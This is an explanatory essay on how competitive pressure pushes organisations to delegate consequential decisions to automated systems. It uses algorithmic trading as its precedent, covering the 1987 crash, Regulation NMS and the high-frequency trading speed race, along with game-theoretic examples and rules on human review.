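# Delegating consequential decisions to AI under competitive pressure, with algorithmic trading as a precedent

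## What delegating a decision means, and why rivals push each other into it

Delegating a decision to a machine means giving a computer system the authority to make it, and often to carry it out, without a person deciding each case. For example, a bank's software may refuse a loan application that no employee has read, or an investment firm's program may choose when to sell a share and send the order. People still choose the goal and the limits, but they set rules that cover thousands of cases instead of judging each one.

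Trading firms delegated early, and computers began taking over parts of their work in the 1970s. By 2017, algorithms managed over half of American equity trading, according to *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Large language models, which work directly with ordinary text, have since made it possible to delegate decisions in lending, hiring, customer service and research too.

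Organisations hand decisions over partly because machines decide better or more cheaply, and partly because their rivals have already done so. Competitive pressure here means the loss an actor expects if it keeps a slower or costlier way of deciding while its rivals do not. Davey describes accepting the risk of faulty software as a simple choice for a trading firm, since the technology can keep it in business, but the consequences for the rest of society are much less clear. Given this difference, some writers on AI worry more broadly that competition could lead societies to hand over, one by one, decisions they would rather keep.

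### Advising, deciding and executing

Recommending the sale of a share, deciding to sell it, and sending the order are three different steps. A single product may do all three, which is partly why saying that someone "used AI" for a decision tells us little about who made it.

The standard vocabulary for delegation comes from research on how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. On a trading desk, software might gather prices and compute a forecast while a person chooses and places the trade. Or a person might choose the trade and leave a program to split it into small orders through the day.

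They used a ten-level scale for the choice itself. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and tells the person less and less about what it did, until at level 10 it acts without regard to people. Delegation as defined above begins at level 6, the lowest level at which the computer can act without anyone's approval.

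Three phrases summarise this scale. A person is in the loop if they approve each decision, on the loop if they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if they do neither in time to affect the outcome. These categories match fairly well with an older, shorter scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995), which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes in a review of aviation automation.

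| Endsley and Kiris's mode | Who decides | Who acts | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | Person | Person | Does everything |
| Decision support | Person, after a suggestion | Person | In the loop |
| Consensual AI | System, if the person concurs | System | In the loop |
| Monitored AI | System, unless the person vetoes | System | On the loop |
| Full automation | System | System | Out of the loop |

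Whether a supervisor can intervene "in time to matter" depends on speed as well as authority. A supervisor may have full authority to stop a trading program, but if the program completes a trade in a thousandth of a second and the supervisor needs a few tenths of a second to react, the supervisor can stop only later trades. Speed alone can therefore move a person from on the loop to out of the loop, even if nobody's formal duties change.

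A person can also be nominally in the loop while doing little of the work. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count both passive monitoring and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, although the table above places the second in the loop. Their criterion is whether the person is still working on the problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge found a related difficulty in chemical plants and on flight decks. Designers automate normal operation and expect the operator to take over in abnormal conditions, so the operator faces the hardest moments of the job after long spells with little practice at it. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

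Legislators have begun to address this worry in statutes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who has authority to approve, modify or override a decision, is trained for the task, considers the primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the machine's output and "does not default to the system output". A clerk who clicks "approve" on every recommendation would not meet this definition, even though the clerk would ordinarily count as being in the loop. But the statute requires companies to offer such review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which allows them to take the cost of human reviewers' time into account.

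### What makes a decision consequential

How much it matters that a person delegates a decision depends on its stakes, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many people it binds. A film recommendation is trivial, and the viewer can ignore it. A refused mortgage can keep a family from buying a house, though another lender may approve them, while a missile launch can't be reversed.

The Colorado statute defines a consequential decision as one that affects a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The definition also covers prices that would in effect shut the person out, but it excludes routine scheduling, advertising and content moderation. The law covers advice as well as automatic decisions. It applies whenever a system's output is a more than trivial factor in a decision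 and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking applicants. Colorado's governor signed the act on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Canada's federal government instead grades decisions by their impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in April 2023, sets four levels. Effects are usually "reversible and brief" at level I and "irreversible and perpetual" at level IV. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments determine the level with a questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, whose 65 risk questions yield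 up to 169 points. Good safeguards can reduce the score by 15%. The guidance suggests more frequent reassessment where a system handles high volumes or affects many clients. This makes sense because an error in a shared rule affects every applicant the rule covers, while an official who misreads a file wrongs only one.

Both schemes concern decisions about individuals, so neither helps much with a sell order or a military warning, which can bind thousands of people who never applied for a decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) offers a grid that applies more widely. It sorts decisions by how consequential and reversible they are, and by how well someone can independently verify the machine's work. When the consequences are high and verification is weak, people make the decision and the machine mostly retrieves and summarises information.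 When the consequences are high but verification is strong, the machine may prepare the action, but a person approves it. Small, reversible and easily checked actions can run automatically within limits. A bank can correct a draft memo before anyone uses it, but a trading order has already had an effect once it reaches the market.

Financial firms seem to have kept roughly to that pattern, at least by their own account. Sisodia cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, in which firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI and described only 2% as fully autonomous. These are percentages of uses, not of decisions, and a single autonomous trading system may make more decisions in a morning than all of a bank's loan officers make in a year.

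The grid is an untested proposal, and it applies to one institution at a time. A bank can use it to decide how much to delegate given the task, but it doesn't account for what rival banks are doing.

### A game between two firms

In a simple game, two firms sell the same service and share a yearly profit of 20. Each can have its staff review every decision or delegate the decisions to a system. If both review, each earns 10. If only one delegates, it serves customers faster, so it earns 15 and its rival earns 5.

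The system sometimes fails, so each firm that delegates causes an expected loss of 3 to itself and 3 to its rival. An expected loss is an average over good and bad years. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 300 in a given year is an expected loss of 3, even though most years would pass with no loss. The loss to the rival is an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. In a market, it might arise when one firm's faulty program drives down the price of shares that the other firm also holds.

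A firm that delegates alone therefore earns 15 minus 3, or 12, and its rival earns 5 minus 3, or 2. If both delegate, they split the 20 evenly again, and each loses 3 to its own errors and 3 to the other's, leaving each with 4.

If a firm's rival reviews, the firm earns 12 by delegating and 10 by reviewing. If the rival delegates, the firm earns 4 by delegating and 2 by reviewing. Delegating earns more in both cases, so both firms delegate and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 10 each by reviewing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has made a mistake, and neither needs to believe that the machine improves anything. A promise to keep reviewing would not hold by itself, because either firm could gain 2 by breaking it. Firms that can observe each other and expect to compete for years are more likely to keep reviewing, and an enforceable rule would bind them both.

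By delegating, a firm gains 5 of business, or wins back the 5 it has lost, and loses 3 through its own errors. Since 5 is more than 3, it delegates. It does not count the 3 that its decision costs its rival.

Suppose the delegating firm bears the whole loss of 6 itself, with everything else as before. Delegating alone now earns 15 minus 6, or 9, which is worse than the 10 from reviewing. Against a rival that delegates, reviewing earns 5 and delegating earns 4. Reviewing is better whatever the rival does, so neither firm delegates. Bearing any more than 5 of the loss would be enough to deter a firm, because delegating gains it only 5 before the loss.

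Real firms fit this version imperfectly. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty trading software. The loss was nearly four times its 2011 profit, and Davey notes that the damage stayed with Knight. Knight had still put the software into use, to stay competitive in a new trading venue. Bearing its own losses restrains a firm only if it estimates them correctly beforehand, and only up to the amount it can pay. Creditors, customers or taxpayers bear the rest, which recreates the externality.

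In the last version, each firm's decision to delegate causes a loss of 3 to itself and 3 to its rival, as in the first version, but when both delegate, the profit they share rises from 20 to 34. Each firm then receives 17, loses 6 and keeps 11. Delegating is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms are under the same pressure to delegate, but now they end up with more than the 10 they each started with. This happens only if the shared profit exceeds 32.

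| What the firms do | Original game | Delegator bears its whole loss | Delegation by both raises profit to 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both review | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| One delegates alone | 12 and 2 | 9 and 5 | 12 and 2 |
| Both delegate | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 11 and 11 |

Evidence that firms felt forced to delegate therefore doesn't show that delegation did harm. Even if both firms are better off, the table leaves out the effects on everyone else. Customers may gain from lower prices or faster service, but they may also suffer from errors that don't hurt the firms.

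Each change of assumption corresponds to something one can look for in a real case, and together they give three questions to put to every case that follows:

1. Is the machine better, counting its rare failures as well as its ordinary performance?
2. Who bears its errors?
3. Can an actor that holds back survive?

The game has so far assumed that both firms survive. A firm that goes on reviewing while its rival delegates earns only 2. If it needs 3 a year for rent and salaries, it closes, and only firms that delegate remain. If customers are loyal, however, a firm that delegates alone might win only 2 of business instead of 5. It would then earn 12 minus 3, or 9, which is less than it would earn if it went on reviewing. How much business moves, and how fast, differs from one trade to the next.

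### Rivalry and the other motives

Many organisations would delegate decisions even without rivals. Software may cost less than staff, process cases that arrive faster than people can read them, or be more accurate or consistent. Officials can also point to a score they followed when a decision goes wrong, whereas they have to answer alone for a mistake they made by overriding it. Canada's departments do not compete for their clients, and the stated aims of their directive are efficiency, accuracy and consistency. The government's questionnaire includes a section for recording the reasons for automating.

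One way to separate rivalry from other motives is to ask what a firm would do if its choice didn't affect how much business it won. In the original game, a delegating firm would then earn 10 minus 3, or 7, and would stay with review, so rivalry fully explains the decision to delegate. If delegating also saves 4 in wages, the firm earns 11 and would delegate even without a competitor. Most real cases will mix the two motives, because a firm that saves on wages can also undercut its rivals. So a whole industry automating within a few years is weak evidence of competitive pressure. Better evidence would be firms that switched only after a rival did, or firms that lost business because they held back.

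### How a market maker meets the problem

Financial markets show this pressure in an unusually pure form, which a few terms help explain. For each security, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is at $9.99, and the best offers to sell are for 300 shares at $10.01 and another 300 at $10.02. The two-cent gap between the best buying and selling prices is the spread. A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread. Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Here, a buyer of 600 shares would pay $10.01 each for the first 300 and $10.02 each for the rest. If the market makers withdrew and the next offer to sell was at $10.50, the same order would push the price up sharply.

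If news then makes the share worth $10.10, a market maker still offering 300 shares at $10.01 loses nine cents on each, $27 in all, to the first trader to act on the news. It can widen its spread to cover such losses, but then customers go to a rival with a narrower one. Or it can change its prices before others trade at the old ones, which soon means changing them faster than any person can approve.

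## Trading decisions pass to computers, 1970s to 2005

In the 1970s, computers began carrying orders but people still decided how to handle them, so market makers did not yet have to change prices faster than a person could approve. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange introduced Designated Order Turnaround (DOT), an electronic system that sent small orders from brokers' offices directly to the trading floor. A printer on the floor put each order on paper, and a specialist dealt with it. Specialists were the exchange's market makers. Each had the sole right to make the market in a particular stock and, in return, a duty to keep trading orderly by buying and selling from their own holdings.

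The exchange gradually allowed larger orders through DOT, and investment firms began using it for program trading, buying or selling a whole basket of stocks at once. By the 1980s they could also trade the same basket through index futures, contracts traded in Chicago whose value follows a share index such as the S&P 500. When the futures became unusually cheap compared with the shares, index arbitrageurs bought the futures, sold the shares through DOT and kept the difference. Their trades kept the two prices close, but also spread any wave of selling from Chicago to New York.

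### Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance went further, because a formula determined how much to sell. Its customers were mostly large investors such as pension funds, which wanted to gain from rising share prices without risking a large loss. The firms that sold it used computer models to calculate how much of a fund to hold in shares at each level of the market.

The simplest rule of this kind starts with a floor, the value below which the fund must not fall. Suppose a fund is worth 100 and its floor is 90. The difference of 10 is its cushion. The fund holds four times the cushion, or 40, in shares and the other 60 in cash. If shares fall 10%, the 40 becomes 36 and the fund is worth 96. The cushion is now 6 and the target for shares is 24, so the fund sells 12. If shares had risen 10% instead, the fund would have been worth 104, its target would have been 56, and it would have bought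 12.

In general, a fund that holds *m* times its cushion in shares must sell (*m* − 1) × *x* of its original shareholding when prices fall by a fraction *x*. In this example, that is 3 × 10% of 40, or 12. A higher multiple increases both the gains when prices rise and the selling when they fall. The floor holds only if the fund can sell as prices fall. A sudden fall of 25% would use up the cushion of 10 before the fund had sold anything.

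A single fund can follow this rule without trouble, since its sales hardly move the market. But if many funds follow it, the same fall makes all of them sell at once. If their combined sales push prices down by another 5%, each fund has to sell again, as the table shows.

| | Shares before selling | Cash before selling | Cushion | Target for shares | Fund sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
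| After a 10% fall | 36 | 60 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| After a further 5% fall | 22.8 | 72 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 3.6 |

The first round of sales can cause the second without any new information about any company. This is the same kind of externality as in the two-firm game, because each fund's sales protect it but lower the price at which the others must sell.

President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, to investigate the crash of October 1987. It estimated that portfolio insurers were managing $60 to $90 billion of shares by then, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Pension fund managers who bought the insurance typically put more money into shares, because they expected to be able to sell quickly if prices fell. They would have had this reason to buy it even without competitors, so the growth of portfolio insurance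 is poor evidence of competitive pressure.

People also kept some control over how closely they followed the formula. Over the weekend before the crash, one adviser told a client that the model required the client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. That client had followed the model exactly until then, but portfolio insurers as a group had fallen behind. The Brady Commission calculated that their models called for at least $12 billion of sales by Friday's close, and they had made less than $4 billion.

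### The crash of 19 October 1987

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, after news of a larger trade deficit than investors expected and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Prices dropped about 10% in three days. Because the insurers traded by formula, some trading firms could work out that they still had a great deal to sell, so the firms sold first and hoped to buy back more cheaply.

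On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The Brady Commission found that portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, over 40% of futures volume excluding trades by the floor's own market makers. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares on the New York Stock Exchange, roughly a tenth of its total volume. Even so, they sold only a small fraction of what their models required.

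The older automation failed under the load. Brokers entered orders for 396 million shares into DOT, and the printers on the floor could not keep up. After about 2 p.m. many arbitrageurs stopped using DOT because they could no longer tell what price they would get. Without their purchases, futures fell far below the value of the shares, and that gap deterred potential buyers of shares.

Human market makers did not reliably steady prices either. Specialists bought about $486 million of stock on Monday, but 30% of the specialists in a sample of 50 large stocks sold more than they bought. Some dealers outside the exchange stopped answering their telephones.

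The Brady Commission concluded that the news started the decline and that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by insurers and a few mutual funds helped turn it into a crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC (1988), which oversees futures markets, doubted this "cascade" theory. It thought the interaction of futures and shares could produce at most a brief technical adjustment, which resulted from a change in what investors thought shares were worth rather than causing it. In its *Final Report* (1988), an inquiry for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, linked the gaps between the two markets to trading delays, late price reports and the actions of some specialists. Both bodies had reasons to defend futures trading, but they may still have been right. Joseph Grundfest, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American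 stock markets, compiled a bibliography of the rival studies. In *October 19* (Grundfest, 1988), he referred to a comparison with *Rashomon*, the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

Some of the evidence favours the sceptics. London's market had fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, and mutual funds sold more shares in New York than the insurers did. If forced selling had pushed prices below what investors thought shares were worth, prices should have recovered once the selling eased. The Dow lost 769 points between 13 and 19 October, closing at 1,738, then regained roughly a fifth to a third of the loss within days and settled between 1,900 and 2,000. This rough test suggests that the insurers deepened the fall, but that most of the decline had causes that outlasted their selling.

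The Brady Commission recommended circuit breakers, meaning price limits and trading halts coordinated across shares, futures and options. Wall Street traders generally thought its proposals too radical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). But American exchanges adopted market-wide halts later that year. If the Dow fell by a set number of points in a day, trading would stop everywhere for a set period.

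Coordination mattered because the markets were closely linked. On Tuesday 20 October the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped futures trading for 50 minutes. Most insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose 125 points within 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, so did the insurers' sales, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. A halt doesn't change the formula, so a fund that needs to sell 12 before the halt still needs to sell 12 afterwards. But it gives buyers time to come forward and people time to decide whether to keep following the formula. Exchanges had to revise their halts after later crashes, when trading had become much faster.

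### Software traders against people

In the trading pits, people stood together and shouted their offers. During the last quarter of the twentieth century, most of them moved to terminals (Snashall and Cliff, 2019, *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*). They typed their orders, and a central computer collected them in an order book that everyone could see. People still chose every price, so the move itself delegated very little, but it put the market in a form that a program could read and respond to.

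IBM researchers tested how well programs could trade by having people and software trade with each other in the same laboratory market for the first time (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001, *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction*). In a continuous double auction, which most large financial exchanges use, buyers and sellers can announce a price at any moment, and anyone can accept it. The Foresight Institute's *Software agents make better commodities traders* describes a set-up in which six people traded against six programs, with half of the participants buying and half selling.

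Each program used one of two published strategies. The first adjusted its profit margin as the market moved. The second used recent trading to estimate how likely others were to accept each possible price, and chose the price with the highest expected profit. Software can act far faster than people, so the researchers slowed the programs down. In the slow version, each program slept for about five seconds at a time and woke early only when a trade took place. In the fast version, it slept for about one second, and any new offer also woke it.

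The software earned more than the people in all six sessions. In a later review, *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (2011), De Luca, Szostek and colleagues measure efficiency as a trader's profit divided by the profit it would have made if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, where supply matches demand. People averaged 87.6% and software 102.6%. A score above 100% means that the software took some profit that would otherwise have gone to the people. The people lost more than the software gained, so some of the possible profit went to no one.

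Prices also stayed far from equilibrium. This surprised the researchers, because earlier markets made up only of people or only of software had settled close to it. A firm that installed a better software trader could therefore gain while the market as a whole worked less well.

Six short sessions are thin evidence, and according to a review by De Luca and colleagues, nobody published a replication for ten years. De Luca and Cliff, who both co-wrote the review, ran the first replication and again found that software beat people. They then tested a newer software strategy against people and reported the same result in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*. All these experiments tested bargaining over a price. The participants did not have to judge whether a company was worth owning or whether a pension fund should take more risk.

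### Automatic quotes and Regulation NMS

In 2001 American stock markets finished replacing sixteenths of a dollar with cents, which cut the smallest spread from 6.25 cents to one. A market maker who bought and then sold 300 shares at the smallest spread now earned $3 before costs, down from $18.75. A rival could also take first place in the order book by improving the price by one cent. Both changes made frequent, low-cost price updates more valuable, which favoured software.

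At the start of 2003, specialists at the New York Stock Exchange were still publishing the best buying and selling prices by hand. Early that year the exchange began phasing in autoquote, a system that updated these prices automatically whenever the order book changed. Some stocks received it before others, and Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used this staggered introduction as a natural experiment.

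Stocks with a lot of algorithmic trading might have narrow spreads because algorithms narrow them, or because traders use algorithms more in stocks that are already easy to trade. A simple comparison of stocks cannot separate these explanations. Autoquote gave algorithms faster information and so increased algorithmic trading, but only in the stocks that had it, so researchers could compare those stocks with others that were still waiting for it. If the exchange did not choose the order in which stocks received autoquote according to how their spreads were about to change, a difference in spreads that appears when autoquote starts points to autoquote's effect.

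In large companies' stocks, both the spreads that market makers quoted and the spreads that traders actually paid narrowed. Market makers' losses to better-informed traders also fell. Hendershott and colleagues concluded that algorithmic trading caused liquidity to improve. An ordinary investor pays part of the spread on each trade, so this is evidence that delegation benefited people outside the firms that chose it, and much better evidence than the IBM experiment.

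The conclusion depends on the assumption that autoquote affected spreads only through algorithms, but autoquote also gave human traders faster information, and they may have contributed to the change. Hendershott and colleagues found the benefit in large stocks in particular, so the result may not apply to small companies, whose shares often trade too rarely for constant price updates to make much difference. An improvement in ordinary trading in 2003 is also weak evidence of how algorithms would behave in a crash.

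Regulators soon made it harder for exchanges to keep quoting manually. An older rule generally required brokers to trade at the best displayed price, even when a person had to confirm it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade-Through Rule Reform*, the New York Stock Exchange's "largely manual" system usually had the best price but not always the fastest or most certain trade. Some large investors and electronic markets argued that speed and certainty could be worth more than saving a penny a share.

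In 2005 the SEC approved *Regulation NMS*. Its Order Protection Rule required trading venues to adopt procedures to prevent trades at prices worse than a protected quotation elsewhere. The rule protected only automated and accessible quotations (SEC, 2006), so if a specialist offered the best price by hand, other venues could now ignore it.

A venue that kept people in the loop therefore risked losing business under the new rule, even if it offered better prices. This is closer to the competitive pressure of the two-firm game than anything in the history of portfolio insurance, although a regulator did much to create it. The exchanges reacted before 2007, when firms first had to comply. Investment Executive's *Regulation NMS is accepted by the SEC* reports that observers cited the SEC's decision as one reason for the New York Stock Exchange's bid for Archipelago and Nasdaq's purchase of Instinet,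 both electronic markets. Two of the SEC's three Republican members had voted against the rule, arguing that it would harm competition.

By 2005 specialists had lost the job of publishing each new price, but they still handled much of the trading in New York. Across the industry, people chose which companies to invest in and how much risk to take, wrote the trading programs, and decided when to use them. Snashall and Cliff (2019) date the sharp fall in the number of human traders to the previous 15 years, so most of it came after 2005. They add that large banks and fund managers, which once competed to hire the best traders, now also compete for the people who design trading algorithms.

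## The race for speed among trading firms, 2005 to 2022

After 2005, trading programs competed less with people and more with one another. High-frequency trading (HFT) is algorithmic trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds (thousandths of a second) or microseconds (millionths of a second) and holds positions only briefly. By the late 2000s, HFT firms had taken over market making on most trading venues, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on market design. To become faster still, they rented space for their computers next to the exchanges' own, sent prices between cities by microwave, and moved their trading programs from software onto specialised hardware. Exchanges keep precise records of every order, so economists have measured this race in unusual detail.

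### How latency arbitrage works

Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it. In latency arbitrage, a fast trader profits by accepting an out-of-date offer before its owner can withdraw it.

Suppose a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 index trades in New York at about $100 a share, and a market maker there offers to sell 1,000 shares of the fund at $100.01. In Chicago, the price of S&P 500 futures jumps, which makes the fund worth $100.05 a share. The offer is now four cents too low. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel it, while other firms' programs send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange's computer handles these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If an order to buy arrives first, its sender gains about $40 and the market maker loses the same amount. Traders call this sniping, or picking off a stale quote.

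All the firms in this example can see the Chicago price and know what it means for the fund, so they compete only on speed. A market maker who cancelled offers by hand would lose the race nearly every time. Even a market maker that never wants to snipe anyone must automate its cancellations, because its customers would go to a rival if it widened its spread enough to be safe.

### Why every firm pays for speed

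In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied the futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The two prices move together almost perfectly over an hour, but their movements are almost unrelated over a millisecond because news of a change in one takes time to reach the other. Each gap between the prices is a brief chance to buy the cheaper instrument and sell the more expensive one.

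The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit from each one hardly changed. Competition reduces the profit on a sale in most industries, but here it only raised the speed a firm needed to win, and this one trade remained worth about $75 million a year. Even 97 milliseconds is too short for a person to react, so machines had already replaced people in this trade by 2005, and firms spent later money on beating other machines.

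Budish and colleagues explain this with a model, which a small example can illustrate. Five equally fast firms trade the fund. One is the market maker, and the other four try to snipe its stale offers. If snipers always got there first, this would cost the market maker $100 a day. But the exchange handles one message at a time, so luck decides which of the five firms comes first. The market maker therefore cancels in time one time in five and loses $80 a day on average, while each sniper gains $20.

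The market maker also earns $100 a day from the spread that ordinary investors pay. Competition sets this amount, which leaves the market maker with $20, the same as each sniper. If it earned more, a sniper would switch to market making and undercut it, and if it earned less, it would switch to sniping. Suppose being fast enough to compete costs each firm $20 a day. If it cost less than firms could win, more would join.

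| Dollars a day | Spread from investors | Result of the races | Cost of speed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast market maker | 100 | −80 | −20 | 0 |
| Each fast sniper | 0 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| Slow market maker in its place | 100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

Investors pay $100 a day, and the five firms spend all of it on speed. If all five kept their old equipment, each would still win a fifth of the races and save the $20 it spends on speed. But a firm that upgraded alone would win every race, so they all upgrade. The delegation game had the same structure, except that its two firms bore all the costs. In the speed race, an agreement not to upgrade would help the firms but not investors, who would still pay $100 a day because one firm's message would still arrive first.

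The profit that firms compete for depends on how often and how far prices jump, not on how quickly firms respond. When a faster link becomes available, the firms buy it and none gains an advantage over the others. This fits the record from 2005 to 2011, when trading opportunities became much shorter without becoming less profitable.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

The trade between Chicago and New York is one of many, and the others are harder to measure. An exchange's public data feed lists standing offers and completed trades but leaves out failed attempts, so it shows only the winner of a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had obtained with its legal powers. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages on the shares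 of 350 large companies, from 43 trading days in 2015.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book, within at most half a millisecond, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come that close together. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the second message to reach the exchange won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

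The races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds per trading day but accounted for 22% of trading by value. A cancellation came first in only about a tenth of the races, so market makers usually failed to withdraw their quotes before another firm traded on them.

The average race was worth only about £2. Total race profits equalled 0.53 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of the value traded outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. Including futures, bonds and currencies would raise the total.

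The worldwide estimate is the weakest of these numbers, since it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange. The 17% figure holds only if market makers would pass the whole saving on to their customers. Budish had proposed a remedy for latency arbitrage before he helped to measure it, so he had some stake in finding a large problem. But the frequency and duration of the races come almost directly from the exchange's records, and they are hard to explain in any other way. Even on these estimates, Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about the cost, though it matters more to large investors.

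The model's firms are identical and none of them ends up ahead, but in London six firms accounted for over 80% of all the wins and losses. Aquilina and colleagues cite research on Swedish data in which the faster HFT firms earned significantly more than the slower ones. Most firms may have become faster only to keep up, but the leaders seem to have gained, which gives them a reason to oppose any change in the rules.

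High-frequency trading (HFT) is still a large part of trading. O'Connor, who works for the broker Liquidnet, writes in *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined* (2025) that market makers and HFT firms account for close to 45% of American share trading. WatersTechnology's earlier *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* put HFT at just over half in America and between 24% and 43% in Europe. The difference doesn't establish a decline, because sources vary in which firms they count as HFT.

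The races probably continue. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of Chicago Mercantile Exchange data, treats races as the leading explanation for transactions a few microseconds apart. It can't confirm this, because the exchange's public feed leaves out failed attempts.

### What investors gained from fast trading

Defenders of HFT can point to the autoquote study of 2003, in which more algorithmic trading led to narrower spreads in large stocks. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic markets brought "clear, measurable improvements" in the cost of trading, but they add that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. By then programs were already updating prices automatically, but most of the spending to make trading microseconds faster was still to come.

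Whether later HFT helped investors depends on what the fast firms were doing. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) separates HFT that supplies liquidity, by posting offers for others to accept, from HFT that demands it, by accepting others' offers. A sniper demands liquidity, but traders may also do so for other reasons. Public data don't identify HFT firms, so the researchers trained a program on 2009 Nasdaq records that do, then used it to estimate both kinds of activity in 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to 2023.

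An increase of one standard deviation in liquidity-supplying high-frequency trading (HFT) was associated with spreads 28% lower, while the same increase in liquidity-demanding HFT was associated with spreads 38% higher. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the link between liquidity-supplying HFT and lower spreads became 28% stronger, even though spreads widened sharply overall. This counts against the common worry that fast market makers withdraw whenever markets are under stress, but evidence from a crisis that lasted months may not apply to a crash that lasts minutes, such as the one in May 2010.

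There is a similar split in price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect information. Ibikunle and colleagues note that most research finds fast trading gets existing news into prices sooner. But prices also depend on investors who do research before the news is public, and they do less of it if faster traders take the profit. Liquidity-demanding HFT was associated with 18% less of this early information in prices before earnings announcements, and liquidity-supplying HFT with 9% more.

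These are associations, and they may partly reflect which stocks HFT firms choose to trade. Ibikunle and colleagues tried to correct for this, but their method depends on an assumption nobody can test directly, so they put more weight on the direction of the effects than on their size. The opposite signs are still informative, because they show that an average over all HFT would combine a benefit with a harm.

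Averages also can't show whether the latest increase in speed was worth its cost. When a London firm wins a race by 10 microseconds, the price becomes accurate 10 microseconds earlier than it would have without that firm. Probably no investment decision depends on so small a difference. A market maker that can cancel its quotes sooner can offer a narrower spread, but if snipers buy the same equipment, its chance of cancelling in time is no better than before. Narrow spreads are therefore good evidence for delegating price updates to a program, but not for spending more to make it slightly faster.

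### Attempts to slow the race

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. If the Chicago price jumped early in the period, the market maker would have time to cancel its offer at $100.01. If it failed to cancel, the snipers would all be in the same auction, where arriving first would not help. They would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards $100.05 and leave them little profit.

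Being faster would still help if the jump came just before the auction, when only the fastest firms had time to react. But a firm with a 100-microsecond advantage would benefit in only a thousandth of each tenth-of-a-second period. The auctions would remove most of the reason to buy speed, but they wouldn't return the decision to people, who can't react in a tenth of a second.

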